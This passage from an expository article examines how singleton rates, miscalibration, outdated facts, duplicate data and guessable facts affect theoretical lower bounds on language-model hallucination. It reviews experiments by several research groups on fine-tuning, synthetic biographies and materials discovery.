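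New facts and changed facts affect the bound differently. A new fact, such as the result of an election held after the cutoff, is missing from the training data. If 5% of questions concerned such facts and the rest followed the training proportions in the earlier example, the share of questions with missing answers would rise from 6.9% to about 11.6%. The singleton rate would stay the same because it is calculated from text written before those events.

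A model could in principle detect that a question is about a date after its training and abstain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that some models instead hallucinate about events far beyond their actual training period, even though the cutoff they state is too early.

When a fact has changed since the training cutoff, the training text may contain the old answer thousands of times, so the singleton rate for such facts can be close to zero while the model's answer is reliably wrong. Suppose that users ask only about famous people, that 10% of their questions are about facts such as who currently holds an office, and that a fifth of those answers have changed since the cutoff (these numbers are also invented). Outdated answers would then make 2% of replies wrong, twice as many as the 1% with missing birthdays.

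*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models handle such changes, using 3,511 questions about who governed, coached, chaired or owned something in a given year, and compared the answers with dated records. One model was a version of Meta's Llama 2 whose data ended in September 2022. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Tom Wolf, who was governor when its data ended, instead of Josh Shapiro. When asked who coaches the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, it named someone who had never held the job. Only the second answer resembles the blind guess in the theorems.

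Outdated and invented answers look alike in a model's output, but a simple classifier that read the models' internal activations could tell them apart, with accuracy scores of 0.89 to 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A second classifier detected whether a fact had changed since training, with scores of 0.83 to 0.95. Existing methods based on the model's uncertainty or on signals of correctness scored only 0.49 to 0.57 at this task. So telling a model to answer only when it is confident, which can help with questions about strangers' birthdays, is unlikely to prevent outdated answers.

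The main recall tests largely leave out errors caused by stale training data. SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric require answers that stay true, and fewer than 2% of the questions in AA-Omniscience, which appeared in 2025, became answerable that year. In *ListQA* (2026), a test whose answers are lists, every model did better on timeless questions than on ones tied to a particular time. *ListQA* attributes this to how often the training text repeats the facts, which is a different cause from staleness. Compared with ordinary use, the main tests probably contain too many rare facts and too few changing ones.

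### Copies and changing text in the training data

The singleton rate can also be misleading about the training source itself. The Good–Turing estimate treats every statement as an independent draw from the source, but on the web one statement often leads to others, as when news sites reprint an agency story. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data contain duplicates and aren't independent draws. Their proof covers an ideal setting, so it doesn't show that a singleton count from a real corpus gives the right floor.

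Suppose someone duplicates every document in a training set. No fact now appears exactly once, so the singleton rate is zero and the formula gives no lower bound on hallucination. Yet the same facts are still missing from the data, and a model would still have to guess them. The theorem doesn't cover data of this kind, so applying its formula here would be a mistake.

Removing duplicates can cause the opposite mistake. In the earlier example of ten statements about five people, the singleton rate was 30%. If the three statements about Ben were copies of one post, removing two of them would leave eight statements and four singletons, a rate of 50%. If the software kept only one statement of each fact, the rate would be 100%, however few facts were still missing from the data.

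The right count would treat copies of a text as one mention and count independent mentions separately. If three newspapers each looked up Ben's birthday, their reports would be three draws from the source, but three reprints of one article would be a single draw. Software for removing duplicates usually compares wording, which only roughly indicates whether two texts have the same origin.

Kalai and Vempala discuss whether any facts appear only once in a corpus that might cover the entire web, and they mention that developers try to remove duplicates. They don't estimate how many of these singletons deduplication creates. If it creates any, the singleton rate partly reflects how a developer prepared the data.

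Cleaning the training data also changes the proportions a model learns. If cleaning removed mostly reprinted stories about celebrities, the share of famous people in the earlier example might fall from 90% to 70%. If the missing share within each group stayed the same, the missing mass would rise from 6.9% to 18.7%, even though the model would have the same facts available and users would ask the same questions.

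The source also changes while developers collect text from it. An article published the day before the cutoff may appear only once because it is new, not because it is obscure. Kalai and Vempala make an exception for such recent publications when they argue that references should rarely be singletons. A singleton count over text from 2005 to 2025 estimates how often another statement from those years would be new. Text from 2026 will probably contain a larger share of new facts because it also covers later events, and the singleton rate is too low for questions about those facts.

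## What happens when facts are related and some false answers are easy to rule out?

Even if users ask about the same mix of facts as the training text contains, the floor can be wrong because of how facts relate to one another. In the birthday example, each statement contains one fact, has 364 equally plausible alternatives, and provides no information about anyone else's birthday. A biography, by contrast, contains many facts, some with only a few possible alternatives, and one fact often helps a reader infer another. The 2023 proof excludes such cases by assuming that a document holds at most one fact, that falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, and that, given the training data, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another (regularity).

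### Documents with many facts

Kalai and Vempala use the one-fact assumption to treat a collection of documents as a sample of facts. Each document is then one draw from the source, and the share of generated documents that contain a falsehood equals the share of generated statements that are false. They make this assumption to simplify the notation and say that one could extend the model to documents with several facts.

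An obituary might give a date of birth, a home town, a career and the names of relatives. The Good–Turing estimate still works for related facts like these if we remove one document at a time and check how many of its facts appear in no other document. The singletons are then the facts that appear in exactly one document, and the estimate is their number divided by the total number of facts stated, counting each fact once for each document it appears in.

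But the estimate becomes less certain because the facts come in groups. A million facts from 50,000 obituaries amount to only 50,000 independent draws. If the sampling term in the 2025 bound reflected this smaller sample, it would rise from 0.12 to about 0.45, and the bound would give no floor for any singleton rate below 45%.

Kalai and Vempala concede that having several facts in a document might make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case their bounds would not apply. They don't explain how, but one possibility is that the facts constrain each other. If an obituary says that someone died in March 2020 aged 84, the birth year must be 1935 or 1936, so a model that gets the date of death and the age right has only two birth years to choose from.

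Long answers also give a model more chances to be wrong. If an answer makes ten claims and each independently has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. So about 40% of such answers contain at least one falsehood. With thirty claims, about 79% do.

These figures assume that errors are independent. If a model gets either everything or nothing right about each person, 5% of its ten-claim answers contain a falsehood. If no answer contains more than one falsehood, the share is 50%.

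Claims also become slightly less reliable as answers get longer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that 94.5% of the claims in biographies were correct when the instructions asked for 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at around 500. For long descriptions of facts, the share fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. A longer biography has to include less familiar details, so the decline need not mean that one error causes the next. But these results don't support the idea that having more facts in a text makes each one more reliable.

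The number of claims affects whether a biography contains a falsehood much more than this decline does. If a biography made one claim every ten words (an invented figure) and errors were independent, 43% of the 100-word biographies and over 99% of the 500-word ones would contain a falsehood. Had the error rate per claim stayed at 5.5%, the figure for the 500-word biographies would still be 94%.

Any comparison with the floor depends on what we count. The singleton bound sets a minimum for the share of single-fact replies that are false. For open-ended requests such as biographies, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a reply with one or more falsehoods as a single error, though they add that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination. In the *Nature* version, they avoid the difficulty of replies with several vague claims by analysing an abstract set of errors. That is enough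 for their general theorem, but the singleton bound assumes one correct answer per question, so it gives no floor for whole biographies.

Suppose the lower bound on errors is 5% per claim and a model's error rate is exactly 5%. Then 40% of its ten-claim answers will contain a falsehood. The bound accounts for all of these errors, but comparing the 40% with the 5% would make it seem to account for only an eighth of them.

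Conversely, padding an answer with well-known facts can make its error rate look lower without correcting any errors. If a model invents an obscure person's birthday and adds nine well-known facts about their home town, only 10% of its claims are false.

We could instead treat each whole biography as one statement. This satisfies the one-fact assumption but violates regularity, because a new biography can consist entirely of facts the model has seen. Almost every biography is unique, so the singleton rate would be close to 100%, and applying the bound would wrongly suggest that nearly all of a calibrated model's biographies are false.

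### Questions with few possible answers

The proof needs falsehoods to outnumber truths so that a statement the model makes up is almost certainly false. At 99% confidence, the correction in the 2023 bound stays below one percentage point only if there are more than 30,000 falsehoods for every truth. The 2025 bound subtracts two divided by the number of wrong answers, which is below one percentage point when there are more than 200 wrong answers.

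| Question | Wrong answers | Correction in the 2025 bound | Error rate of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Multiple choice with four options | 3 | 0.67 | 75% |
| Birth month | 11 | 0.18 | 92% |
| US state of birth | 49 | 0.04 | 98% |
| Birthday | 364 | 0.005 | 99.7% |
| Full date of birth within a given century | about 36,500 | 0.00005 | over 99.99% |

With a singleton rate of 20%, the lower bound on the error rate disappears for four-option questions, but most of it remains for questions whose answer is a US state. Errors can still be common where the bound disappears, because someone guessing at random among four options is wrong three times out of four on average.

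Kalai and colleagues therefore prove a separate bound for questions where exactly one reply is valid, which means that "I don't know" counts as an error. With C options, it is:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × (lowest misclassification rate)

The last factor is the lowest error rate that any classifier built from the same family of models could achieve on the separate task of judging whether a given answer is valid, when half the answers are correct and half are random wrong ones. For facts with no pattern, this rate can be as high as 50%, and the bound is then 1 − 1/C. That is the error rate of a blind guess, 50% for true-or-false questions and 75% for questions with four options. The bound doesn't subtract anything for miscalibration.

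If the training data lacks the answers to only 20% of the questions, the lower bound on the error rate is 10% for true-or-false questions and 15% for questions with four options. Having few possible answers therefore lowers the error rate below the missing mass, because some guesses are correct, but by much less than the singleton formula suggests.

The number of possible answers also depends on how precise a statement is. For references, Kalai and Vempala suggest leaving out authors' middle names and other minor variations, because these would create cases between fact and hallucination. A model can also give a vaguer answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". A blind guess at the season is wrong 75% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the exact date.

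More negative statements are true than false. "Ana was not born on 3 May" would be true for 364 of the 365 possible birthdays, so a model could make up many of these with few errors. But people rarely write such sentences, so a calibrated model would rarely produce them.

### Facts that a model can guess

A world can be perfectly regular even when some facts are much more common than others. Kalai and Vempala describe one in which a few facts come up constantly and most almost never. It is regular because the true statements, and the common ones among them, are chosen at random, so the training data contain no information about the unseen statements. The 2025 theorem serves the same purpose by assuming that each correct answer is chosen at random from a list of equally likely candidates.

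Nationality is a simple exception. A model that has read about many people called Haruto or Giulia can often guess the nationality of another person with the same name. Suppose the answers to 20% of nationality questions are missing from the training data, and the model guesses these correctly 70% of the time. If it answers all the other questions correctly, its error rate is 30% of 20%, or 6%. For a calibrated model with a very large training set and nearly 200 possible countries, the 2025 formula would still give a floor of about 19%, roughly three times the actual error rate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because nationalities violate its assumptions and so the formula doesn't apply here.

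The 6% also assumes that the model always gives the most likely answer. A model that instead picks answers in proportion to their probabilities would say "Japanese" only 70% of the time when there is a 70% chance that the person is Japanese. It would be right in about 49% of such cases, plus a few where it happened to pick the correct other nationality. Its overall error rate would be about 10%, so even when facts are guessable, imitating the variety of the training text produces more errors than always giving the best guess.

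Kalai and Vempala discuss a similar exception, "predictable eaters", whose lunches a model can guess from their habits. Their relaxed version of regularity lets an unseen statement be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, and the correction grows in proportion to r. In the earlier example of a million possible lunches, the correction was 0.0003. If a model could guess just one person's unseen lunch with 70% confidence, r would be about 700,000 and the correction about 210, so the lower bound would no longer guarantee any hallucination.

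One person's predictable habits would barely change how often the model hallucinates, but they remove the lower bound because r depends on the single most predictable statement. Kalai and Vempala expect the hallucination rate to fall only if many people eat predictably, because a model could learn their patterns. The relaxed formula doesn't distinguish one predictable eater from many.

Some statements that are missing from the training data follow from statements that are in it. Kalai and Vempala point out that if the data include a particular lunch that someone ate at a restaurant called Salumeria, then that person has eaten at Salumeria at some point. Counting the second statement as a missing fact would overstate how much the model has to make up.

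Their framework also uses an unusual definition of truth, which Das and Srivastava explain counts any statement the training source could produce as a fact. If the source is Wikipedia, a correct inference that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala say this simplification could be removed without changing their results. But measuring hallucination with the simplified definition in a model that reasons well will count some true statements as errors.

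Guessable facts can also increase hallucination when a model is free to abstain, because the model may guess more often even though each guess is more accurate. Suppose a model says "I don't know" whenever it lacks a birthday but always guesses a missing nationality. It makes no errors on the missing birthdays but gets 30% of the missing nationalities wrong. This is one possible explanation for Lu and colleagues' finding that models hallucinated more about invented subjects when a simple formula could supply a plausible answer.

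### How many educated guesses are true?

Uzunoglu and colleagues replace regularity with a theory that allows for educated guesses. They are interested in scientific discovery, which the original assumptions nearly rule out. They define a discovery as a true statement that was not in the training data.

All possible statements fall into three groups. Observed statements are those in the training data. Candidates are unseen statements that the data make plausible but do not confirm or rule out, such as the formula of an untested compound that resembles known ones. All other unseen statements are arbitrary, and the regularity assumption still applies to them. Given the training data, each candidate's probability of being true lies between α and β.

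Let γ be the average probability that the candidates a model generates are true, giving more weight to those it generates more often. The expected ratio of true to false candidates in its output is then:

true candidates : false candidates = γ/(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.7, the model produces seven true candidates for every three false ones, and if γ is 0.1, it produces one for every nine. Once training is over, the model's probabilities are fixed, so on average a share γ of the probability it gives to candidates falls on true ones. Since γ can't exceed β, no training method can raise the ratio of true to false candidates above β/(1 − β). Research that stays close to what is known has a β near 1 and few failures, while more ambitious research has a lower α and produces more false ideas for each true one.

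A model may also generate arbitrary statements, nearly all of which are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues call the share of its unseen output that falls into this category leakage, or ρ. It follows from their definitions that, on average:

hallucination rate ≈ (probability the model gives to unseen statements) × (1 − (1 − ρ)γ)

Suppose the model gives 20% of its probability to unseen statements and γ is 0.7. With no leakage, its hallucination rate is 6%, as in the nationality example. If half of its unseen output is arbitrary, the rate is 13%. If all of it is arbitrary, the rate is 20%, as in the original theory.

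Uzunoglu and colleagues also derive limits on how much of a model's output should consist of discoveries. They assume that the model never puts candidates and observed statements in the same probability group. For a perfectly calibrated model with a very large training set, the limits are:

α(1 − ρ) × singleton rate ≤ expected discovery rate ≤ β × singleton rate

Miscalibration lowers the first limit and raises the second. For example, if the singleton rate were 20%, α were 0.1, and β and leakage were both 0.5 (all invented values), between 1% and 10% of the output would be discoveries, which is a wide range. Uzunoglu and colleagues also acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice.

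The same reasoning gives a weaker lower bound on hallucination. If no unseen statement has more than a 70% chance of being true, at least 30% of what a model says beyond its training data is false on average, so a lower bound of 20% falls to 6%. Calculating this weaker bound requires an estimate of how easy the facts are to guess, which singleton counts do not provide.

### Experiments with materials and DNA

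Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the link between singletons and discovery by further training two openly available models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. They varied the share of singletons in the training set from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and kept the number of examples constant.

In the materials task, a model had to give an exact chemical formula from a list of elements, some desired properties and a description of the crystal's geometry that didn't reveal which atom was where. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. Both models' original training data ended before the test formulas appeared.

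In the genomics task, a model received a 200-letter stretch of DNA and a desired change in its regulatory activity in three types of human cell. It had to find the single edit that had produced that change in a published dataset. The researchers chose the test examples at random and kept them out of training.

The models first learned to give direct answers from 10,000 materials examples or 20,000 genomics examples, with three separately sampled training sets at each singleton rate. They then learned from 4,000 more examples that included reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In the tests, a model gave either one answer or 16, and succeeded if any answer exactly matched the target.

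More singletons led to more correct new answers in both fields, for both models, after both stages and with either number of attempts. The table shows the share of test materials for which gpt-oss-20b found the right formula within 16 attempts after the second stage.

| Information in the prompt | No singletons | 50% singletons | 100% singletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including the crystal's geometry | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
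| Without the crystal's geometry | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

Most of the gain came above 50% singletons. Between 0% and 50%, the success rate with the geometry rose by only 1.2 points, and each of the two rates has a standard error of 0.7 points.

The share of singletons affected false answers differently in the two tests. On held-out materials from the 2024 copy of the database, gpt-oss-20b gave more correct and more incorrect formulas that were not in its training data as the share of singletons rose, as the theory predicts. On the materials from 2025, however, 98% to 99% of its output was new whatever the share of singletons, so the additional correct answers replaced incorrect ones and the hallucination rate fell.

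Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift between the training and test data. About 72% of the 2025 test materials used element combinations that were absent from the training data. So singletons in the training data can be associated with more hallucination on one set of questions and less on another.

When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the second-stage materials examples three or five times instead of once, its success rate no longer rose with the share of singletons. Its calibration error, which had stayed nearly flat after a single pass, now rose with that share. This fits the theory, in which miscalibration reduces the guaranteed rate of discovery.

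These experiments provide only indirect evidence about the singleton rate in the original theorem, because the researchers defined a singleton differently. In the materials task, a singleton was a set of elements that appeared in only one training example, not a formula that appeared only once. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for example, have different formulas but contain the same two elements. In the genomics task, a DNA sequence was a singleton if no other training example shared more than 150 of its letters. The researchers also chose the singleton rates themselves instead of drawing random samples from a source, so these rates aren't Good–Turing estimates of missing mass.

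Training sets with more singletons might produce better results simply because they are more varied. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues built sets of 10,000 examples with between 0% and 40% singletons. Every set covered 5,000 combinations of elements. Success still rose with the share of singletons, so the number of combinations can't explain the whole effect. But the examples also became less evenly distributed. With no singletons, every combination had two examples, while with 40%, 4,000 combinations had one example each and the other 1,000 had six each. The experiment can't separate the effect of the singletons from that of the more uneven distribution.

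The researchers also counted a formula as a hallucination whenever it was neither the target nor in the training data. They acknowledge that such a formula might describe a different material that meets the same requirements. The measured rates of false answers may therefore be too high.

A further test kept the training data the same, with a singleton rate of 100%, and varied how much the model could infer from the prompt. When gpt-oss-20b received only the list of elements, it found the right formula within 16 attempts for 13.9% of the materials. With the full description, it succeeded for 27.8%. Adding half of Claude Opus 5's reasoning raised this to 56.4%, and adding all of it raised it to 97.3%. Claude Opus 5 had access to the answers when it wrote this reasoning, so the last two figures don't measure whether gpt-oss-20b could find the formula on its own. Still, the same model with the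 same singleton rate can fail on most questions or on almost none, depending on how much the prompt narrows down the answer.

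## Does hallucination rise with the share of facts seen only once?

If miscalibration stays constant, the lower bound implies that every extra percentage point of singleton rate raises the floor on the hallucination rate by one point. Testing this prediction on a commercial model is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the facts in its training text, let alone of the true statements missing from it. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, avoided this problem by building small artificial sets of facts, so they knew every true statement and how often the source would produce it.

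### Training sets with a chosen singleton rate

Miao and Kearns started with 20,000 facts from IMDb, an online film database. Each fact lists an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They assigned each fact a number of copies, pooled the copies and drew 5,000 at random as a training set.

Miao and Kearns drew the number of copies of each film from a Pareto distribution, in which a few values are very large and most are small. One parameter controls how unequal the numbers are. When a few films have most of the copies, almost every draw repeats one of them, so the singleton rate is close to zero. When the films have similar numbers of copies, most draws give a film that appears only once. If all 20,000 facts were equally common, the singleton rate would be about 78%. Miao and Kearns changed the parameter to move the rate between about 0% and 80%.

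They then trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Such a model can start with the cast of one film and finish with the genre and year of another, because its choice of genre doesn't depend on the actors. Each model generated 5,000 statements. A statement counted as a hallucination if it wasn't among the 20,000 true facts, so true facts missing from the training set counted as correct.

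To measure miscalibration, Miao and Kearns grouped statements to which the model gave nearly the same probability. For each group, they took the difference between the total probability the model gave and the total the source gave, then added these differences and halved the sum. This calculation requires the source's real probabilities, which they knew because they had chosen them.

The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0% to 45% of generated statements, as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 80%. The 2026 revision of the paper gives a hallucination rate of about 0% at a singleton rate of 0%, and about 50% at a singleton rate of 100%.

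### Slope and level

Hallucination rises with the singleton rate, as the theory predicts, but only about half as steeply as it would for perfectly calibrated models. With 5,000 examples, the sampling term in the 2023 bound is about 0.09 at 99% confidence. At a singleton rate of 80%, a perfectly calibrated model would have to hallucinate in at least 71% of its statements, but the bigram model hallucinated in 45%. For the bound to hold, the bigram model's miscalibration must have been at least 0.26.

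Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration tended to rise with the singleton rate. Their line therefore combines two opposing effects on the lower bound, which rises with the singleton rate and falls with miscalibration.

How far the models were above the floor also depends on their miscalibration. If miscalibration was 0.26 at the top of the line, the model's hallucination rate equaled the floor. If it was 0.46, the floor was 25% and the hallucination rate was 20 points above it, though still well below the singleton rate. At the bottom of the line, the hallucination rate and the floor are both about zero.

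Even if hallucination rises with the singleton rate as steeply as the theory predicts, the theory may explain only part of the hallucination rate. Suppose one hypothetical model's hallucination rate always equals the singleton rate, and another's is always 30 points higher because it also mixes up facts it has read. Both rates rise equally fast with the singleton rate. But at a singleton rate of 10%, missing facts account for all of the first model's hallucinations and only a quarter of the second's (10 of 40 points).

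The level of hallucination in these experiments depended on the model. Miao and Kearns report that, with all else equal, n-gram models that use more of the preceding text generally hallucinated less. So the bigram models produced some of their false statements about films because they couldn't connect the end of a statement with its beginning.

The Pareto design can't separate these mix-ups from guesses about missing facts, because making a few films dominate reduces both. When Miao and Kearns used bell-shaped distributions, in which no film dominates, the singleton rate stayed between about 70% and 90%, and hallucination followed it much less closely. That range is narrow, but if the Pareto line applied, hallucination should still have risen by about ten points across it. The dominance of a few facts may therefore affect hallucination separately from the singleton rate.

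Miao and Kearns also tested Google's Gemini without training it. They put more than a thousand invented statements into its prompt and checked the statements it produced in response. Each invented statement described a meeting about a secret message, which was a random string of characters. Over 100 rounds, hallucination rose as the singleton rate in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%. There was again no relationship when the frequencies were bell-shaped. Because nobody can guess a random string, Gemini had almost no way to produce a true statement except by copying one from the prompt, so this test measures how often it copied. The argument that pretraining makes models calibrated doesn't obviously extend to facts that appear only in a prompt.

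All these tests satisfy the theorem's main assumptions by design. The results are good evidence that missing facts cause hallucination under those conditions, but they don't show what share of errors missing facts cause in a model trained on web text.

### Repeating a few training examples

The other main term in the bound is miscalibration. Miao and Kearns counted some of a trained bigram model's training examples a second time to change its miscalibration without changing which facts it had seen. They began with 312 of the 5,000 examples, or about 6%.

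Miscalibration rose sharply after this first step, and the hallucination rate fell. It fell most, by up to half, for training sets with high singleton rates. As Miao and Kearns repeated more examples, miscalibration stayed high for a while, then returned to its original level when they had repeated all 5,000. This is expected because doubling every count leaves the proportions unchanged.

The singleton rate stays constant in this experiment only because Miao and Kearns counted singletons before repeating any examples. Suppose the singleton rate is 80% and all 312 repeated examples are singletons. Counting again after the repetition would give 69%, although the model would have neither gained nor lost any facts. As with copied web pages, the formula requires singletons to be counted among independent draws.

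The experiment supports the role of miscalibration in the formula. But repetition reduces hallucination by moving probability towards statements in the training data, which are all true. Das and Srivastava's innovation rate, the probability of saying something new, therefore explains the result more directly.

Less hallucination comes at a cost in fit to the data. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which only repeats its training texts fails at the basic task of a language model, which is to estimate how likely different texts are. Milder repetition has a milder version of this cost. Pretraining penalises a model by the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the text that occurred. Suppose the source says something new 30% of the time, and the model gives new statements a total probability of u. If the model's probabilities are otherwise right, its extra penalty per statement,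 in bits, is:

extra penalty = 0.3 × log₂(0.3/u) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7/(1 − u))

One extra bit means the model gave the text, on average, half the probability it should have. When nearly all new statements are false, u is also roughly the hallucination rate.

| Probability the model gives to new statements | Extra penalty per statement |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0 bits |
| 15% | 0.10 bits |
| 7.5% | 0.32 bits |
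| 1% | 1.12 bits |
| 0% | Infinite |

In this example, halving the hallucination rate increases the penalty only slightly, but each further reduction increases it by more. A model that never produces anything new receives an infinite penalty the first time the source produces something new.

In the 2026 revision, Miao and Kearns extended the method to fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2, two older openly available models from Google and OpenAI, on made-up biographies. Repeating a small subset of the biographies reduced hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, though the best time to repeat them differed between the two models. Measuring accuracy on biographical facts could miss the drawback shown in the table, which concerns the probability of new text.

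They suggest that developers should reconsider how aggressively they remove duplicates. But they warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts too often, and that too much repetition could stop it from learning rules such as addition. Their experiments don't test whether repetition interferes with learning rules.

### Biographies of invented people

Bigram models are very different from modern language models, most of which are a type of neural network called a transformer. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers entirely on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birth date, a university and an employer, none of which the model could infer from the others. They tested the models on sentence forms the models had not seen for that person, so the models couldn't answer by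 repeating a memorised sentence.

Learning went through three phases. The models quickly learned how common each birth date, university and so on was overall. Then they stopped improving for a long time, and predicted no better than the best possible model with no knowledge of any individual. They started to learn which attributes belonged to whom only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which supports the idea that a model has to read several biographies of the same person before it can learn which attributes belong to that person.

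A model on the plateau can be well calibrated, because the probabilities it gives to birth dates match how common those dates are. Yet nearly every date it gives for a particular person would be false, even if it had already been trained on several biographies of each person, which would make the singleton rate zero. So during ordinary training, a model can pass through a stage where it is calibrated but hallucinates far more than the lower bound requires.

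As soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they became overconfident about people who weren't in the training data. Zucchet and colleagues call this overconfidence "hallucination". It doesn't necessarily produce many more false statements, because any guess at such a person's birth date is almost certainly wrong. But it makes wrong answers harder to detect from the model's confidence, and it is a form of miscalibration that doesn't reduce hallucination.

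Zucchet and colleagues then made some people appear more often than others. This shortened the plateau, but the models learned more slowly about the people who appeared least. With more people or less training time, the models learned most from more unequal data. The Pareto training sets of Miao and Kearns also became more unequal as their singleton rate fell, so a transformer trained on them might hallucinate less partly because it learned the common facts sooner.

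Uzunoglu and colleagues found that in a much larger model, gpt-oss-20b, hallucination rose with the singleton rate even on questions taken from the fine-tuning examples. Those errors can't come from missing facts, because the model had seen every answer.

### Teaching a trained model new facts

In earlier experiments, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) also found a linear relationship, but between different quantities. For *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, they fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on questions about subjects such as places, people and books. They first asked the base model each question many times, and classed the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning set, keeping its size constant, and tested the fine-tuned model on other questions.

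The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. Removing them made little difference. After 50 passes the model had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions was clearly lower than if they had been left out. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a fitted formula:

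accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known examples learned) − 8.3 × (share of unknown examples learned)

Both shares are fractions of the whole fine-tuning set, so learning a set of only unknown facts would lower accuracy by about eight points, and learning a set of only known facts would raise it by about seven.

The singleton bound predicts a different line. Here, a fact is "unknown" if the model couldn't answer questions about it before fine-tuning, regardless of how often it occurs in the training text, and by the end the model had seen every unknown fact 50 times. Many of the errors were also about facts the model used to know, which weren't missing from its training data. After fine-tuning only on unknown facts, it correctly answered 95.6% of the questions about its best-known facts if training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

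*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces the effect and describes similar findings for long answers and for individual claims in instruction data. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), other researchers found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. That would explain how learning one fact can lead a model to answer falsely about another.

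In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation. They first repeated the 2024 experiment using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiment, accuracy on facts the model knew well before fine-tuning reached 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the fine-tuning set contained only known facts.

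They then taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, and two more sets were in between. Every set had 10,000 facts, and the training was the same for each. The table shows how much accuracy the model lost on facts it already knew, and how similar its internal representations of the invented names were to those of real cities before fine-tuning. The maximum similarity is 1.

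| Type of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| One piece replaced by an identifier | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Two pieces replaced by identifiers | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

With a million new facts, the loss was 39 points for names made from pieces of real ones and at most 4 points for random identifiers. In both cases the model saw the same number of new facts the same number of times, so neither count can explain the difference. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that learning about Bergadena changes what the model outputs for similar names, such as Milan.

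This kind of hallucination is also largely avoidable. When Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, it learned the unknown facts almost as well but lost only 2 points of accuracy on known facts, instead of about 15. With 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions and replies, the same method reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

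## How many errors concern facts the model has seen often or can recall another way?

The models that Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned made mistakes about facts they had previously gotten right. The singleton bounds don't account for errors about facts in the training text, so these errors add to the minimum the bounds give. In some cases the model never learned the fact from the text, and in others it learned the fact but doesn't use it when answering a particular question.

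### How often must a model read a fact?

The singleton rate describes an ideal learner that remembers everything after one reading. We can extend the estimate to slower learners. Remove one training statement at random, as in the birthday example, and suppose that a model learns a fact only after reading it k times. If the full data stated the removed fact k times or fewer, at most k − 1 statements of it remain, so the model won't know it. This gives:

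share of questions the model must guess ≈ (training statements of facts that appear at most k times) ÷ (all training statements)

The share of training statements whose facts appear at most k times is the singleton rate when k = 1. In a hypothetical training set, this share might be 10% for k = 1, 20% for k = 10, and 35% for k = 100.

| Readings the model needs | Questions it must guess | Part of those guesses that the singleton rate covers |
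|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | All |
| 10 | 20% | Half |
| 100 | 35% | 29% |

All three models are trained on the same text and can be well calibrated, so their lower bounds on hallucination are about the same. But the slowest learner has to guess 3.5 times as often as the fastest.

Real models need repetition to learn facts, as the small transformers of Zucchet and colleagues seemed to, but they have no sharp threshold. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues looked for the same effect in real training text. For each question in tests such as TriviaQA, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such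 documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to certain questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell, so the relationship is at least partly causal. However, the counts overstate how often each fact appeared in BLOOM's training data, because a document can mention both Marie Curie and Warsaw without stating that she was born there.

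BLOOM dates from 2022, and current models do well on TriviaQA, so BLOOM's error rates are a poor guide to those of today's models. But its errors on questions with thousands of relevant documents are unlikely to come from facts missing from its training data.

### Why a model drops facts it has read

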